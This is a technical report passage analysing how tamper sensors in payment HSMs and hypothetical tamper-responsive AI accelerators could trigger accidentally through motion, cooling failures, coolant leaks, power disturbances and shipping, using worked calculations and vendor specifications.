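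Thales e-Security's *TSPP Security Policy* (2013) describes the security module inside the payShield 9000, an HSM for card payments. While the motion detector is on, any significant tilting or movement is liable to erase the module's battery-backed memory. The module resets itself when the disturbance ends, but this does not restore the erased keys. Customers can turn off the motion and temperature sensors, but not the intrusion sensors. A failed or disconnected battery also erases the memory.

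The newer payShield 10K has sensors for motion, voltage and temperature as well, and Thales (2023) states that it erases sensitive data immediately in any tamper attack. Thales' *payShield 10K Installation and User Guide* gives three sensitivity settings for the motion alarm, which customers can also turn off. The sensor measures acceleration along three axes and filters out gravity. When an HSM tilts by an angle *θ*, gravity produces an acceleration of

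*a* = *g* × sin *θ*

along an axis that was previously horizontal. The last column of the table uses this formula to convert each acceleration threshold into an angle. A milli-g is a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity.

| Sensitivity | Acceleration threshold | Tilt threshold given by Thales | Tilt calculated from the acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 171 milli-g | 10° | 9.8° |
| Medium | 65 milli-g | 6° | 3.7° |
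| High | 25 milli-g | 1.5° | 1.4° |

The two tilt figures agree at the low and high settings but not at medium, where an operator would be safer assuming the smaller angle. On a chassis 70 centimetres deep, a tilt of 1.5° means raising one end by less than 2 centimetres. At the low setting, someone would have to raise it by about 12 centimetres to trigger the alarm. The filter also adjusts as the HSM tilts, so a very slow tilt might not trigger the alarm.

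Vibration can reach the same thresholds. For a steady vibration at frequency *f*, the peak displacement that produces an acceleration *a* is

*x* = *a* / (2π*f*)².

At ten vibrations a second, the high setting corresponds to a movement of about 0.06 millimetres and the low setting to about 0.4 millimetres. The filter may make the real sensor less responsive. Even so, pushing a heavy server into the same rack could plausibly trigger the alarm at the high setting, and nearby building work might do so repeatedly.

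When the alarm triggers, the payShield 10K deletes its local master keys (LMKs), which encrypt the customer's other payment keys for storage. It then reboots and tries to clear the tamper condition. If the condition persists after two attempts, the HSM stays on with limited functions and will not accept new LMKs. Thales distinguishes a medium tamper, which erases sensitive data, from a high tamper, which also disables the unit permanently. A motion alarm appears to be a medium tamper, because customers can reload the LMKs once the movement stops.

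### Moving a payment HSM

Moving an HSM with its motion alarm on will almost certainly erase its keys. Lifting it out of the rack can easily tilt it by more than 10°. A van braking at 3 metres per second squared produces about 306 milli-g, well above the threshold at the lowest sensitivity. Unplugging the HSM may not prevent this. In the payShield 9000, the battery powers the tamper system whenever mains power is off, and it is safer to assume the same of the 10K.

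Turning off the motion alarm beforehand probably doesn't save the LMKs. When an operator changes the alarm from medium to off, the 10K's console displays a message about the LMKs. The HSM most likely requires the operator to erase them first, as it does before some other security changes. Otherwise, anyone with console access could turn off the alarm and carry the HSM away with its keys inside.

The practical solution is to move the HSM without its keys. Thales describes the individual controls, which an operator could combine in this order:

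1. Transfer the workload to other HSMs, and check that the smart cards with the LMK components are readable.
2. Put the HSM into its secure state, which stops communication with the host, and save its settings to a smart card.
3. Erase the LMKs and turn off the motion alarm.
4. Shut down the HSM and have both key holders unlock it from the rack.
5. Pack it in a numbered tamper-evident bag.
6. At the destination, check the bag and the tamper light, restore the settings, turn the alarm back on and load the LMKs.

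The manufacturer, Thales, also delivers a new payShield 10K in such a bag and tells the customer to compare its serial number with the number in the shipping notice. The bag would show evidence of tampering, so it partly replaces the motion sensor during the journey. The HSM still needs padding because its other sensors may remain active, and a high tamper in transit would permanently disable it even though it contains no customer keys.

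Assembling the custodians who hold the smart cards may be the slowest part of the move. If they travel separately from the HSM, a thief who stole it in transit would have neither the keys nor the means to restore them. The custodians would have to make the same journey after an unplanned motion alarm, so a bank with HSMs in a distant data centre has good reason to keep a spare set of cards and custodians nearby.

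## Cooling failures and coolant leaks in AI racks

The liquid cooling in an AI rack can stop removing heat or leak, and either failure matters to tamper sensors. No published experiment appears to have tested a tamper-responsive accelerator under either condition, so its sensors' response has to be inferred from how the racks behave and the limits HSM makers set.

### From the chip to the outside air

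NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers* (2026) gives the thermal design power, the heat that the cooling must handle at full load, as 1,200 W for each GPU and 300 W for each CPU. Together, these chips can give off about 97 kW, and switches, storage and other parts add to this. NVIDIA's *Hardware* gives about 120 kW for the whole rack, and *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* gives 125 to 135 kW for Supermicro's version. Future chips will produce more heat. One Rubin Ultra package will need 3,600 W, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cooling system for a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra NVL72 rack*.

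The heat leaves the building in four steps:

1. It passes from the chip into a cold plate, a metal block through which coolant flows.
2. The coolant carries it out of the tray to a manifold, a pipe at the back of the rack that serves all the trays.
3. The manifold returns the warm coolant to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which contains pumps, controls and a heat exchanger.
4. The heat exchanger passes the heat to the building's own water, which carries it to chillers or outdoor radiators.

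The rack's coolant never mixes with the building's water. Berktold, Gullbrand and colleagues explain this in *Leak Detection and Intervention*, a paper for the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs.

Fans cool the networking and storage parts of the GB200 rack. Lenovo says its version of the next model, the GB300 NVL72, sends 118 kW of heat to liquid and 18 kW to air. The newer Rubin generation has no fans, according to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, and its coolant is 75% water and 25% propylene glycol.

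This coolant can be quite warm. QCT (2025), a server maker, specifies a maximum of 45 °C at the inlet of a GB200 rack and 65 °C at the return, with a flow of up to 130 litres a minute. On Rubin, NVIDIA gives 45 °C in and about 55 °C out. The rise depends on the heat and the flow:

Δ*T* = *P* / (*F* × *c*)

where *P* is the heat, *F* the flow and *c* the heat that a litre of coolant absorbs per degree, about 4 kilojoules. With 118 kW and 130 litres a minute, the coolant warms by about 14 °C.

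Many racks run cooler than the maximum. The manual for NVIDIA's Mission Control management software (NVIDIA, 2025) shows sample coolant readings of 26 °C in and 31 °C out at 71 litres a minute. Those readings imply a heat load of only about 22 kW, so the rack was probably close to idle. *Chip to data thermal resistance to support 30degC coolant* (Artman, 2025) reports that operators and chipmakers were settling on 30 °C, with some interest in warmer coolant for heat reuse and colder coolant for the densest AI systems.

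Some HSMs have temperature limits below what these racks reach in normal operation. The return hose of a GB200 rack can reach 65 °C and still be within specification, but Utimaco's CryptoServer CSe erases its keys at 60 °C.

### How a GPU limits its own temperature

NVIDIA's documentation for its GPU monitoring tool defines three temperature limits. Above the maximum operating temperature, software lowers the clock speed. At the slowdown temperature, hardware cuts the clock speed by a factor of two or more. At the shutdown temperature, the GPU turns off.

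NVIDIA gives these limits for many products as margins below or above the maximum operating temperature, which makes them hard to compare with an HSM's. NVIDIA's *Runbook* lists a slowdown margin of −2 °C for the H100, an earlier accelerator, meaning that the hardware slows the chip at 2 °C above the maximum. A user's readout in the forum thread *Support in understanding temperature semantics of RTX 6000 ADA Generation* shows the same slowdown margin and a shutdown margin of −7 °C. The card was at 44 °C, 47 °C below its maximum, which suggests slowdown at about 93 °C and shutdown at about 98 °C. These figures are for a workstation card, and they are approximate because the two readings may come from different points on the chip. Some accelerators throttle at lower temperatures. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article says that the A100, an older air-cooled accelerator, can reach 85 °C and throttle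 when the room is warmer than 28 °C.

When an H100 passes its slowdown limit, NVIDIA's monitoring software stops sending work to the server, and the warning clears by itself once the chip has cooled. If a tamper sensor erased a device key at the same temperature, a cooling failure that would otherwise need only maintenance would require replacing the hardware.

### When the flow stops

Suppose that coolant stops flowing through a cold plate while its GPU continues to draw 1,200 W. Assume that the plate contains 0.5 kg of copper and traps 0.1 kg of water. Their combined heat capacity is

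0.5 × 385 + 0.1 × 4,186 ≈ 611 joules per °C,

so they warm at 1,200 / 611, or about 2 °C a second. If nothing cuts the load, they are 40 °C hotter after about 20 seconds.

This calculation treats the copper and water as one block at a uniform temperature, with no heat escaping and no coolant flowing. In practice, the pump's gradual stop and the spread of heat into the circuit board would slow the warming. But trapped water mixes poorly, so the copper could also warm faster than calculated, at about 6 °C a second if the water absorbed no heat at first. Only a pump-failure test on a fully loaded rack could show whether the actual warming is faster or slower than this estimate.

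A better estimate also includes the temperature difference between the chip and the plate, and the chip's own protection. If the coolant enters at 45 °C, the plate is 10 °C hotter, and the chip is another 24 °C hotter at full load, the chip starts at 79 °C, which is 34 °C above the coolant. NVIDIA's sample readings support a difference of roughly this size. GPUs in one rack drew about 160 W and ran at about 31 °C, while coolant entered another rack at 26 °C. Scaling that difference of about 5 °C up to 1,200 W gives about 37 °C.

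Take the workstation card's limits of 93 and 98 °C, and assume that the hardware slowdown halves the power and stays on:

- After 7 seconds, the chip reaches 93 °C and slows down. Half as much heat now crosses the gap to the plate, so the chip quickly cools by 12 °C.
- The plate continues to warm, now at 1 °C a second, and the chip warms with it.
- After 24 seconds, the chip reaches 98 °C and shuts down. The plate is at 86 °C and gets no hotter.

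With coolant at 26 °C, the same sequence takes about 34 seconds and ends at the same temperatures.

HSM limits give very different results depending on where the sensor is. The table uses the nominal limits and the 45 °C case.

| HSM limit | Sensor on the chip | Sensor in the cold plate |
|---|---|---|
| Utimaco CryptoServer CSe, erasure at 60 °C | Exceeded in normal use | Reached after 3 s |
| Thales Luna, reset at 80 °C | Reached after less than 1 s | Reached after 18 s |
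| IBM 4767, reset at 83 °C | Reached after 2 s | Reached after 21 s |
| Thales Luna, hard tamper at 88 °C | Reached after 5 s | Not reached |
| IBM 4767, permanent erasure at 90 °C | Reached after 6 s | Not reached |
| Entrust nShield 5s, shutdown at 95 °C | Reached after 21 s | Not reached |

A sensor with IBM's limits on the chip would destroy the device key about a second before the GPU slowed down. The same sensor in the cold plate would only cause a reset, but the margin is narrow. If the chip were 18 °C hotter than the plate at full load instead of 24 °C, the plate would reach 89 °C, and a sensor at the sensitive end of IBM's tolerance would erase its secrets.

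A sensor on the circuit board, away from the cold plate, would have more margin before it reached its temperature limit. Suppose each GPU's share of the board and tray has a heat capacity of 1,800 joules per °C and starts at 45 °C. If the hot plate shared its heat with these parts after shutdown, they would all settle at about 55 °C. The board would reach its peak temperature some time after the GPU had turned off, so the tamper event might appear in a temperature log well after the fault that caused it.

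A reset at the lower limit also helps less than in an HSM, where it halts the processor that produces the heat. On an accelerator, a separate security chip could go into reset while the GPU beside it continued to draw 1,200 W. Unless the reset also stopped the GPU, the temperature would rise the 7 °C between IBM's two limits in less than four seconds.

### Rate-of-change limits

A sensor that responds to how fast the temperature changes would have trouble telling a failed pump from the start of a job. The silicon in a GPU weighs only a few grams, so it stores little heat and its temperature follows its power almost at once. If the power rises from 160 W to 1,200 W, the chip becomes about 21 °C hotter than the cold plate within roughly a second. A pump failure warms the chip at only 2 °C a second, so any limit low enough to catch the failure would also trigger whenever a job began.

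A GPU that throttles or shuts down to protect itself could also set off a detector that guards against sudden cooling, such as from an attacker's freezing spray. Halving the power cools the chip by 12 °C almost immediately, and turning the GPU off at full load cools it by 24 °C.

When a new job starts or the pump fails, the cold plate initially warms by about 2 °C a second. After a new job starts, the coolant carries away the extra heat and the plate levels off about 9 °C hotter, with most of the rise in the first ten seconds. After the pump fails, the plate warms by 31 °C in 24 seconds and stays hot. A sensor that averaged its readings over a minute and triggered at a rise of perhaps 15 °C could distinguish the two, but an attacker would have most of a minute before it responded.

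### When the building stops removing heat

A complete loss of flow should be rare, because CDUs usually have spare pumps. Supermicro's 250 kW model has two that staff can replace while it runs. If the building's chillers fail, the pumps can keep running, so the coolant circulates but gradually warms.

How fast the coolant warms depends mainly on how much liquid the loop contains. Suppose ten racks share a 1,000-litre loop, each rack puts 118 kW into it, and nothing removes heat. The loop absorbs 4 million joules per °C, so it warms by about 0.3 °C a second. Coolant that started at 26 °C would reach the 45 °C limit in just over a minute, and a fully loaded chip that started at 60 °C would reach 93 °C in just under two minutes. Cold water remaining in the building's pipes would extend these times. Operators might have time to shut down the workload themselves, which they could hardly do in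 the seven seconds after a pump failure.

Large operators also have cooling failures. In November 2025, a cooling fault at a data centre near Chicago halted trading for hours at CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest futures markets. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology outlet, reported that the chillers at the data centre of Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth, England, failed during record heat in June 2026, forcing the hospital to postpone some appointments. It also reported in July 2026 that power and cooling problems had disrupted a Google Cloud zone in the Netherlands for 14 hours and 55 minutes.

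The closest case to an AI rack occurred on 20 November 2026 at CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI accelerators. Three minutes after the incident began, CoreWeave posted its first notice, saying that part of one zone had a cooling fault and that it had already powered down some of its computers to reduce the heat (reproduced in outages.live, *CoreWeave*, 2026).

A long outage does not necessarily mean that the chips became very hot, because early shutdowns keep temperatures down and repairs to the building can then take many hours. An operator that reacts as quickly as CoreWeave did might keep protected accelerators below an 88 °C limit throughout. The risk of accidental triggering is greater for a sensor in the room air or on an air-cooled part of the tray if its limit is close to normal temperatures, since turning off the GPUs does not restore the air conditioning.

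### Where leaks start and how sensors find them

Coolant can escape at any joint between the CDU and the cold plates. Berktold and colleagues describe two cases from US national laboratories. In one, cheap O-rings outside the servers let coolant seep out. The leaks were too small to trigger the building's detectors, and staff had to keep topping up the loop until a closer investigation found the cause. In the other, the weight of hanging hoses deformed the seals in the quick disconnects (the fittings that let staff detach a server), and drops appeared on the connectors. Supporting the hoses stopped the leaks on the racks where staff tried it. Lenovo's *Liquid cooling module problems (NeptCore module)* instructs technicians to check for leaks inside a server around the hoses, on the system board and under the cold-plate covers.

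No reliable figure for the leak rate of AI racks seems to be public. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Large scale shipments of Nvidia GB300 servers tipped to start in September* mentions widespread reports of coolant leaks in GB200 systems. Calculating a rate would require published counts of the racks that leaked and the racks in service.

Some leak detectors work indirectly, by tracking the pressure in the coolant loop or the level in its reservoir. Of those that must touch the liquid, the most common is a leak-detection rope, which has two conductors separated by an insulating material. Coolant that touches both conductors lowers the resistance between them. A rope with four conductors can also show where the leak is. But coolant from a very slow leak may evaporate before it reaches the rope and leave only a residue.

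NVIDIA places leak detectors at three levels. Each tray has one sensor for the cold plates and another for its inner manifold. Rope and spot sensors cover the rack and its pipes at the second level, and the CDUs and the building's pipes at the third.

These leak detectors are known to give false alarms. Berktold and colleagues warn that condensation can look like a leak, and that operators who get too many false alarms may start to ignore them. They suggest using two sensors, so that one wet sensor alerts a person and two trigger an automatic shutdown.

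NVIDIA's *Leak Detection* includes a sample log with four "large" leak alarms from two trays between late December 2025 and the end of January 2026. Each cleared after 37 to 108 seconds. Three came from the same tray, two from its manifold sensor and one from its cold-plate sensor. NVIDIA does not explain the alarms, which could have been caused by a brief drip, a loose connection or a deliberate test. Four alarms are too few to estimate a failure rate. If these alarms had also triggered zeroization, both trays would have lost their keys before anyone could look inside.

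### What shuts down after a leak

NVIDIA recommends a response that grows with the area affected.

| Location of the leak | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| Compute tray | The tray's management controller starts a shutdown timer |
| Switch tray | Mission Control turns off the tray |
| Rack | The control systems cut all power to the rack and close its coolant valves in both directions |
| Row | The building's control system cuts power to every rack in the row and shuts down the row's CDU |

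Mission Control also counts the devices that report leaks. By default, it cuts power only to the affected devices if there are one or two, but shuts down the whole rack if three devices in it report leaks. Rules covering wider areas take effect at five devices in a row of racks, seven in a room and eleven in a building.

The order of these steps affects the temperature a sensor measures. If the power goes off one second after the valves close, the cold plate warms by only about 2 °C. If a breaker fails to open, the closed valves cause the same loss of flow as a failed pump, and the GPU has to rely on its own thermal protection.

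NVIDIA's response to a leak protects the GPUs by cutting the power, because voltage would damage wet electronics. A healthy backup battery should preserve the keys through the power cut, but it also keeps the tamper mesh live and sensitive to liquid. The tray's electronics could therefore survive the leak, but the tray could still lose its keys an hour later if the coolant spread a few more centimetres and reached the mesh.

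### How liquid could trigger a tamper circuit

A leak-detection rope and a tamper mesh both respond to a change in resistance, but the mesh needs far less liquid. Makers rate their ropes by the number of millilitres that must drip on them. For a mesh, consider two exposed conductors half a millimetre apart, joined by a film of coolant 2 millimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick. The resistance of the film is

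*R* = *d* / (*σ* × *A*)

where *d* is the gap, *A* the cross-section of the film and *σ* the conductivity of the coolant. At an assumed 0.1 siemens per metre, *R* is about 25,000 ohms. If one conductor is at 3 V through a resistor of one million ohms, as in the payment terminal example, and the other is at ground, the voltage falls to about 0.07 V. The circuit would register a short, although the film contains only a ten-thousandth of a millilitre. The rack's own detectors might never respond to the same leak.

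Designers usually seal a mesh in resin, which would keep coolant away from most of it. The vulnerable places are the connectors at its edges, any cracks, and moving contacts, such as those in a case-opening switch. Coolant could also bridge the guard conductors around such a switch.

Condensation is less likely in a warm-water rack, because it forms only on surfaces colder than the dew point. In air at 27 °C and 60% relative humidity, the dew point is about 19 °C, so coolant at 26 °C would leave the tray dry, and coolant at 45 °C has a larger margin. Some operators of very dense systems are interested in colder coolant, which could remove this margin. A loop that starts up in a humid hall before the chips are working also has little heat to warm its coolant. Pure water conducts poorly, but condensation dissolves salts and dust from the board, which make it more conductive.

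A coolant leak could also trigger a voltage sensor. The GB200 rack distributes power at 50 to 51 V, and IBM's card permanently erases its secrets if its 3.3 V supply rises above about 4.2 V. A film of coolant passes far too little current to raise the voltage of a supply line that feeds a whole board, but it could raise the voltage on a high-resistance sensing line between the supply and the tamper chip. The chip would then register a false overvoltage.

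After the alarm clears, someone still has to check for liquid. Lenovo's procedure is to power off the server, unplug its hoses, slide it out and remove the top cover. On a tamper-responsive server, removing the cover could erase any keys that survived the leak.

### One fault, hundreds of chips

A conventional HSM usually overheats alone or with one or two others in the same cabinet, but an accelerator shares its cooling with many other accelerators. ServeTheHome, a server review site, describes a Supermicro coolant distribution unit (CDU) with a capacity of about 1.8 MW, enough for more than ten NVL72 racks. A fault in that unit would affect at least 720 GPUs.

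They would also reach their limits at nearly the same time. Chips working on the same training job tend to draw similar power, so their cold plates would warm together. If their sensors had IBM's tolerance of ±2 °C, the most and least sensitive would trigger 4 °C apart. All would trigger within about two seconds if the temperature rose by 2 °C a second, and within 14 seconds in the slower chiller failure. Differences in flow and load would spread the times further, but probably not enough for anyone to save half the chips after losing the first.

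The CDU in this example has redundant pumps, which make a failure less likely but don't reduce its severity. The pumps may still depend on the same controller, power feed, valves and coolant, and a blocked filter or a bad software update could stop the flow through both.

Suppose that each of 720 chips in ten racks has a 1% chance a year of an accidental trigger. If the triggers are independent, the operator loses about seven chips a year, and 20 spares are nearly always enough. If every trigger comes from a cooling fault that affects all the chips, the average loss is the same, but the operator loses all 720 chips in about one year out of 100 and none in the other years. No reasonable stock of spares would cover that loss, and the manufacturer would have to replace or recertify all ten racks at once.

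Responding to a leak can also erase keys from chips that stay cool and dry. When the control system cuts power to a row of ten racks, 720 tamper circuits switch to their batteries at the same time. If 1% of those batteries were flat, about seven chips would lose their keys, and staff would find out only when the row restarted.

Investigators could compare hundreds of tamper records, which they cannot do with a single dead HSM. If the records showed the same time and sensor type, and coolant temperature rose at that time, this would be strong evidence that the cooling system was the cause. It would not show that the fault was accidental, because the rack's owner controls the pumps and valves and could have caused it deliberately.

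## Power events, shipping and servicing of AI racks

A fault on the electricity grid can affect far more accelerators at once than a cooling failure, because many data centres may share the same transmission lines. Usually, little of the disturbance reaches the chips. Power enters the building at medium voltage and passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries take over when the grid falters. Power shelves in the rack convert the supply to about 50 V of direct current, and regulators beside each processor reduce this to about 1 V. Each stage can absorb some disturbances but can also fail and create new ones.

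### Grid dips and the Virginia event

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge-protection device failed on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia. Automatic switches tried repeatedly to reconnect the line, which often works after a lightning strike, but this fault was permanent. The attempts led to six faults in 82 seconds, according to the *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. Each fault lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, and the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

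About 1,500 MW of data-centre load then left the grid when the data centres' own controls, not the utility, switched it to backup power. The computers therefore probably kept running.

Many of these controls count voltage dips. Typically, three dips within a minute cause a data centre to switch to backup power, and it stays there until staff reconnect it by hand. In Virginia, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load left the grid at that moment. The load did not return for hours, although the six dips lasted only a third of a second in total.

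A larger transfer followed on 22 July 2026, again after a fault on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia. According to PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, data centres with a load of 2,970 MW disconnected first. This raised the grid voltage, which caused a second group to disconnect. In total, about 3,800 MW of load disconnected, the largest such event PJM has had.

If that load had consisted entirely of GB300 NVL72 racks, which Lenovo rates at 135 kW each, it would have included about 28,000 racks and two million GPUs. An accidental trigger in one of every 10,000 GPUs would have disabled about 200.

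### What the UPS and power supplies absorb

Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, review measurements from such events and describe three common ways to carry a rack through a dip:

- A double-conversion UPS rebuilds the supply continuously, so the rack is isolated from the grid.
- A UPS in "eco" mode passes grid power straight through to save energy and takes over within a few milliseconds of a dip.
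- Batteries in the rack hold up the direct-current supply for tens of seconds.

In the second case, capacitors in the rack's power supplies have to cover the gap. If no power comes in, they last for

*t* = *C* × (*V*₀² − *V*₁²) / (2*P*)

where *C* is the capacitance, *V*₀ the starting voltage, *V*₁ the lowest usable voltage and *P* the load. In its guide to the GB200 rack, NVIDIA (2025) describes eight power shelves, each with six 5.5 kW supplies, for a rack that uses about 120 kW. When all 48 supplies are working, each carries about 2.5 kW. With an assumed 3 millifarads and a fall from 400 to 300 V, a supply lasts 42 milliseconds at that load and 19 at its full 5.5 kW. Either is long enough for a UPS in eco mode to respond, but five of the six Virginia dips lasted more than 42 milliseconds.

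A power supply can also keep drawing some power during a dip. Cheerla and Yogarathnam cite a data centre of about 200 MW in the western United States that stayed on the grid when the voltage at its switchboard fell to half of normal. Its current doubled from 1,400 to 2,800 amps, which kept the power roughly constant. Other equipment is more sensitive, and measured dropout thresholds for IT equipment mostly fall between 50% and 70% of normal voltage, depending on how long the dip lasts.

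Servers may reset or shut down if a voltage dip lasts longer than the equipment can withstand, as *Reducing Data-Center Load Transfers with Ride-Through-Aware Voltage Control* (2026) explains. A UPS cannot help if the fault is between the UPS and the rack. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that short circuits in a data centre's own cables can cause dips that server power supplies cannot tolerate, even when the grid is healthy. They also describe a Meta data centre where the power supplies interacted with the building's wiring and produced oscillations at 49 and 71 Hz.

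### Which events could cross a voltage limit

The table assumes a tamper sensor like IBM's, which resets the module at low voltage, erases its secrets at high voltage and keeps running on a battery when main power fails.

| Event | What reaches the tray | Likely effect on the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Grid dip with a double-conversion UPS | Almost nothing | None |
| Grid dip with a UPS in eco mode | A gap of a few milliseconds, which the power supplies cover | None if the supplies are healthy |
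| Transfer to generators | Steady power from the UPS, then from the generators | None from voltage, but cooling may stop for a time |
| Emergency shutdown, or a UPS that fails | Complete loss of power | Reset, then a switch to the battery |
| Swings in the training load | Small changes on the 50 V supply and larger ones beside the GPU | Depends on which supply the sensor monitors |
| Failed voltage regulator | Possibly a large overvoltage | Permanent erasure |

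Most grid events would therefore only switch a protected accelerator to its battery and use very little of the battery's charge. The HSM battery described earlier holds about 1,900 milliamp-hours and supplies about 20 microamps, so an eight-hour power cut would use less than one part in 10,000 of its capacity.

A low-voltage limit could still cause unnecessary resets. Lenovo specifies an input of 47.5 to 51.5 V for the compute trays in its GB300 rack. IBM's reset limit on its 5 V supply is 4.8% below the nominal voltage, which on a 50 V supply would be 47.6 V. A security module with that limit on the rack's main supply could go into reset while the voltage was within Lenovo's range. Scaled the same way, IBM's erasure limit would be about 63 V. A rise in grid voltage would be unlikely to push the rack's supply that high, because the power shelves regulate their output. In the 2024 event, the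 grid voltage peaked at only 7% above normal.

A failed regulator is more dangerous. If it put the full 50 V on a 3.3 V line, the sensor would trigger, but the overvoltage would probably also destroy the electronics. The erasure would then add little damage, unless a separate security chip had survived and the manufacturer could otherwise have moved it to a new board.

Overheating may be the more serious risk from a grid dip. NERC notes that cooling equipment is also sensitive to voltage disturbances. If the dip stopped the coolant pumps or chillers while the UPS kept the GPUs running, the chips could overheat as in the cooling failures described earlier, even though the tray's voltage log would look normal.

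Grid operators want data centres to disconnect less readily. Cheerla and Yogarathnam list new rules in Texas and Australia that already require large computing sites to stay connected through specified dips. Many of the rules and proposals they compare call for sites to restore most of their consumption within 0.5 to 3 seconds. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals for large loads to the US federal energy regulator in November. Such rules should lead to fewer long transfers to generators, and therefore fewer cooling restarts. They could also require power supplies to handle more dips without help from a UPS.

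### Power swings during training

Training creates power disturbances inside the rack even when the grid is steady, because the GPUs in a large training job calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports power measurements from racks of H100 accelerators in a production job. The GPUs drew close to their rated power while calculating and could fall almost to idle power while communicating. Most of the variation occurred at 0.2 to 3 cycles a second.

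In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) describe an H100's power falling by 80% within milliseconds, and estimate that a job on 50,000 GPUs could swing between 35 MW and 7 MW. Choukse and colleagues describe peaks above the rated power that last about 50 milliseconds. The rack's power supplies normally shield the rest of the building from these peaks, but not the circuits beside the GPU.

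The effect on a voltage sensor depends on where it is. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that recent Open Compute Project specifications limit deviations in a rack's supply voltage to about 3% when the load changes suddenly. On a 50 V supply, this is 1.5 V either way, which is within the input range of Lenovo's trays.

Variations are larger at the processor. At 1 V, a GPU that goes from 160 to 1,200 W draws another 1,040 amps. If the path from the regulator has an assumed resistance of 50 millionths of an ohm, the voltage at the chip falls by

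1,040 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.052 V,

or about 5%. A sensor with a tight limit on that supply could register a glitch attack whenever the GPUs resumed calculating.

Even a very reliable sensor can trigger accidentally too often if swings are frequent. If each swing has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an accidental trigger and the job produces one swing a second, each GPU would trigger about once every 12 days, and a rack of 72 would trigger about once every four hours. To keep the risk below 1% per GPU over five years of continuous training, the chance per swing would have to be less than one in 15 billion. No practical test could put one chip through that many swings, so a manufacturer would have to test many chips or leave a wide margin between normal variations and the sensor's limit.

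A security chip with its own regulator and a filtered supply would avoid most of these disturbances, but it would be less able to detect an attacker who disturbed the GPU's supply directly.

Several methods already smooth the load, although their purpose is to protect the grid. They differ in how much they would help a tamper sensor:

- **Power limits in the GPU.** The GB200 can hold its power above a set minimum and limit how fast it rises or falls. Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90% of rated power, which increased energy use by 10.5%. With peaks of up to 110% still possible, the remaining swing is at least 20% of rated power. For a 1,200 W chip this is 240 W, and the voltage change in the example above would shrink from 52 to 12 millivolts.
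- **Energy storage in the rack.** Jensen and colleagues built a 10 kW prototype that uses filters and a battery to spread sudden changes over tens of seconds, as seen from the grid. NVIDIA's GB300 racks have capacitors that cover changes of up to 60 milliseconds. Neither reduces the swing between the GPU and its own regulator, so a sensor there would gain little.

The smoothing built into the GPU may not last as long as the hardware. Choukse and colleagues say that the GB200 has a counter for the feature's limited lifetime, and they consider the feature's expected life reasonable compared with the typical five years for a GPU. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* says that power smoothing in some newer NVIDIA racks lasts one to two years, depending on use. If a manufacturer set a tamper limit assuming that smoothing was always on, accidental triggers could begin when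 the feature wore out.

### From the factory to the data hall

A protected accelerator's tamper sensors could trigger before the buyer first switches it on. Lenovo assembles its liquid-cooled racks at the factory and tests them again as complete racks before delivery. It ships the GB300 rack filled with pressurised nitrogen instead of coolant, so workers have to remove any test coolant before shipping and refill the loop on site. The next table lists what could happen to a rack whose tamper sensors were already active.

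| Stage | Ordinary events | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly and testing | Staff run the rack at full load and open trays that fail | Heat, a leak or an open cover |
| Preparation for shipping | Staff drain the coolant and add nitrogen | Coolant left near a tamper circuit |
| Road and air freight | Vibration, tilting, knocks and cold | Temperature, movement or a broken contact |
| Customs | Officials may open the crate or X-ray it | A case switch or an X-ray sensor |
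| Storage | The rack has no mains power | A flat battery |
| Installation | Staff move the rack, connect it and add coolant | A knock, a leak or condensation |

The empty cabinet weighs 185 kg, each of the 18 compute trays 29 kg and each of the nine switch trays 17 kg. With two network switches, the total is about 880 kg, not counting the power shelves, manifolds and cables. Workers need lifting equipment to move a rack this heavy, and even a small drop can jolt it hard.

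Public shock and vibration limits for GB200 and GB300 racks are hard to find. NVIDIA tells buyers of a related system, the DGX B300, to keep it away from vibration and physical shock, but that advice includes no numerical limits. As a rough guide to what manufacturers allow, an older conventional Dell server in storage can withstand a shock of 71 times gravity for 2 milliseconds and vibration of 1.88 times gravity.

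If the shock rises and falls smoothly, it produces the same change in speed as a fall of about 4 cm without a rebound. A tamper contact weighing a tenth of a gram would need only 0.07 newtons to stay in place, so the 0.5-newton spring in the payment terminal example would hold it easily. However, vibration within Dell's limit would be a problem for a motion sensor, because the limit is 11 times the threshold of the payShield 10K's least sensitive setting. A rack with a similar sensor would have to be shipped with the sensor turned off.

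### Cold and heat in transit

The shipping limits for AI racks are wider than those for many HSMs. The IBM erasure limits in the table are for the most sensitive card.

| Equipment and condition | Lowest temperature | Highest temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Lenovo GB300 rack, no coolant | −40 °C | 70 °C |
| Lenovo GB300 rack, filled with purified water | 5 °C | 70 °C |
| Lenovo GB300 rack, filled with water and glycol | 10 °C | 70 °C |
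| Supermicro GB300 equipment, not operating | −40 °C | 60 °C |
| IBM 4769, shipping | −34 °C | 60 °C |
| IBM 4769, erasure | −35 °C | 88 °C |
| Utimaco CryptoServer CSe, erasure | −10 °C | 60 °C |

Lenovo's limits allow a GB300 rack without coolant to be shipped at −38 °C. If it had IBM's tamper sensors, the rack could lose its device keys at that temperature, and with Utimaco's it could lose them on an ordinary winter night. The manufacturer would have to narrow the whole rack's shipping limits to match those of its most sensitive security component.

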